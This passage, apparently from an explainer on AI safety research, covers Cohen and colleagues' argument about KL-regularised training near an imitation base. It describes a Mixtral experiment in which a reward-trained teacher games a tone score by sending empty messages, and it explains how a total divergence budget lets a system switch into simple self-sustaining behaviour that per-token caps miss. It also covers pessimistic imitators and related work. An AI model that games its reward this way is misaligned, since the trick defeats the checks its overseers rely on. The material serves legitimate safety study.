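2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which is enough to describe the event, the score and the search for a good policy. An extra Δ bits of length lowers its weight by a factor of 2<sup>Δ</sup>.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data lowers the second one's weight relative to the first.
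4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of its probability to the switch. A system that makes the switch and never goes back is at most Δ bits from the imitator, however long it continues.

The limit of 2<sup>Δ</sup> applies to the largest density ratio as well as the average, so the problem is the base rate. With Δ = 15, the imitator makes the switch at least 1 time in 32,768, even if people never make it, and 15 bits of selection can make it certain. More training data helps only because the simplest events have then already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

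They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and a system trained from another copy played a teacher, which was rewarded when the student's replies had a positive tone. The conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits). With the larger budget, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which count as neutral and earn half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, empty messages were the natural continuation and used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

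If a budget of 10 nats applies equally to every output, it allows an output to become about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the trained teacher is probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. A separate model, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one 89% of the time and to the 10-nat one 85% of the time. The experiment shows a system using few nats to switch into simple behaviour that then sustains itself. That behaviour, silence, is not catastrophic, and the experiment does not show a system working out a clever policy from its score, as in the theorem.

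When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the total budget fixed, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token had fallen. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. A total of 28.9 bits (20 nats) spread over 256 tokens is only about a tenth of a bit per token. A strict cap on each step would stop a system from making the switch all at once, but five steps of 3 bits each would still allow a gradual 15-bit switch.

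A system can also be close to the imitator but infinitely far from the people it imitates. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, and the imitator takes it 1 time in 1,000. A system that copies the imitator exactly is zero bits from the imitator but infinitely many bits from the people. Training the imitator makes the divergence of the people from the imitator small, but the risk here depends on the divergence of the imitator from the people, which can still be infinite.

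Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base. For each action, their *pessimistic* imitator uses the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and a system within any finite number of bits of the imitator can never take that action. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the people do, so a system within b bits of the imitator is also within b bits of the people. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it.

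Later work distinguishes the danger of the base distribution from the danger of selecting among its outputs. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans could cause extinction. This is compatible with the earlier paper, since a rare behaviour in an imitator can stay rare until something selects for it. A comment on the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* recommends quantilizers when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and describes an unsafe base as a bigger problem than the statistical drawbacks of filtering.

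A large divergence can be fine when the score is good. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to be cautious instead of relying on closeness to the base. Removing the KL penalty led to a large divergence with both an ordinary reward model and the pessimistic one. Results were poor with the ordinary model, but with the pessimistic one the system did better than it had with the penalty. A guarantee like the quantilizer's doesn't cover this result, because the result depends on the reward model being right about the outputs that selection favours.
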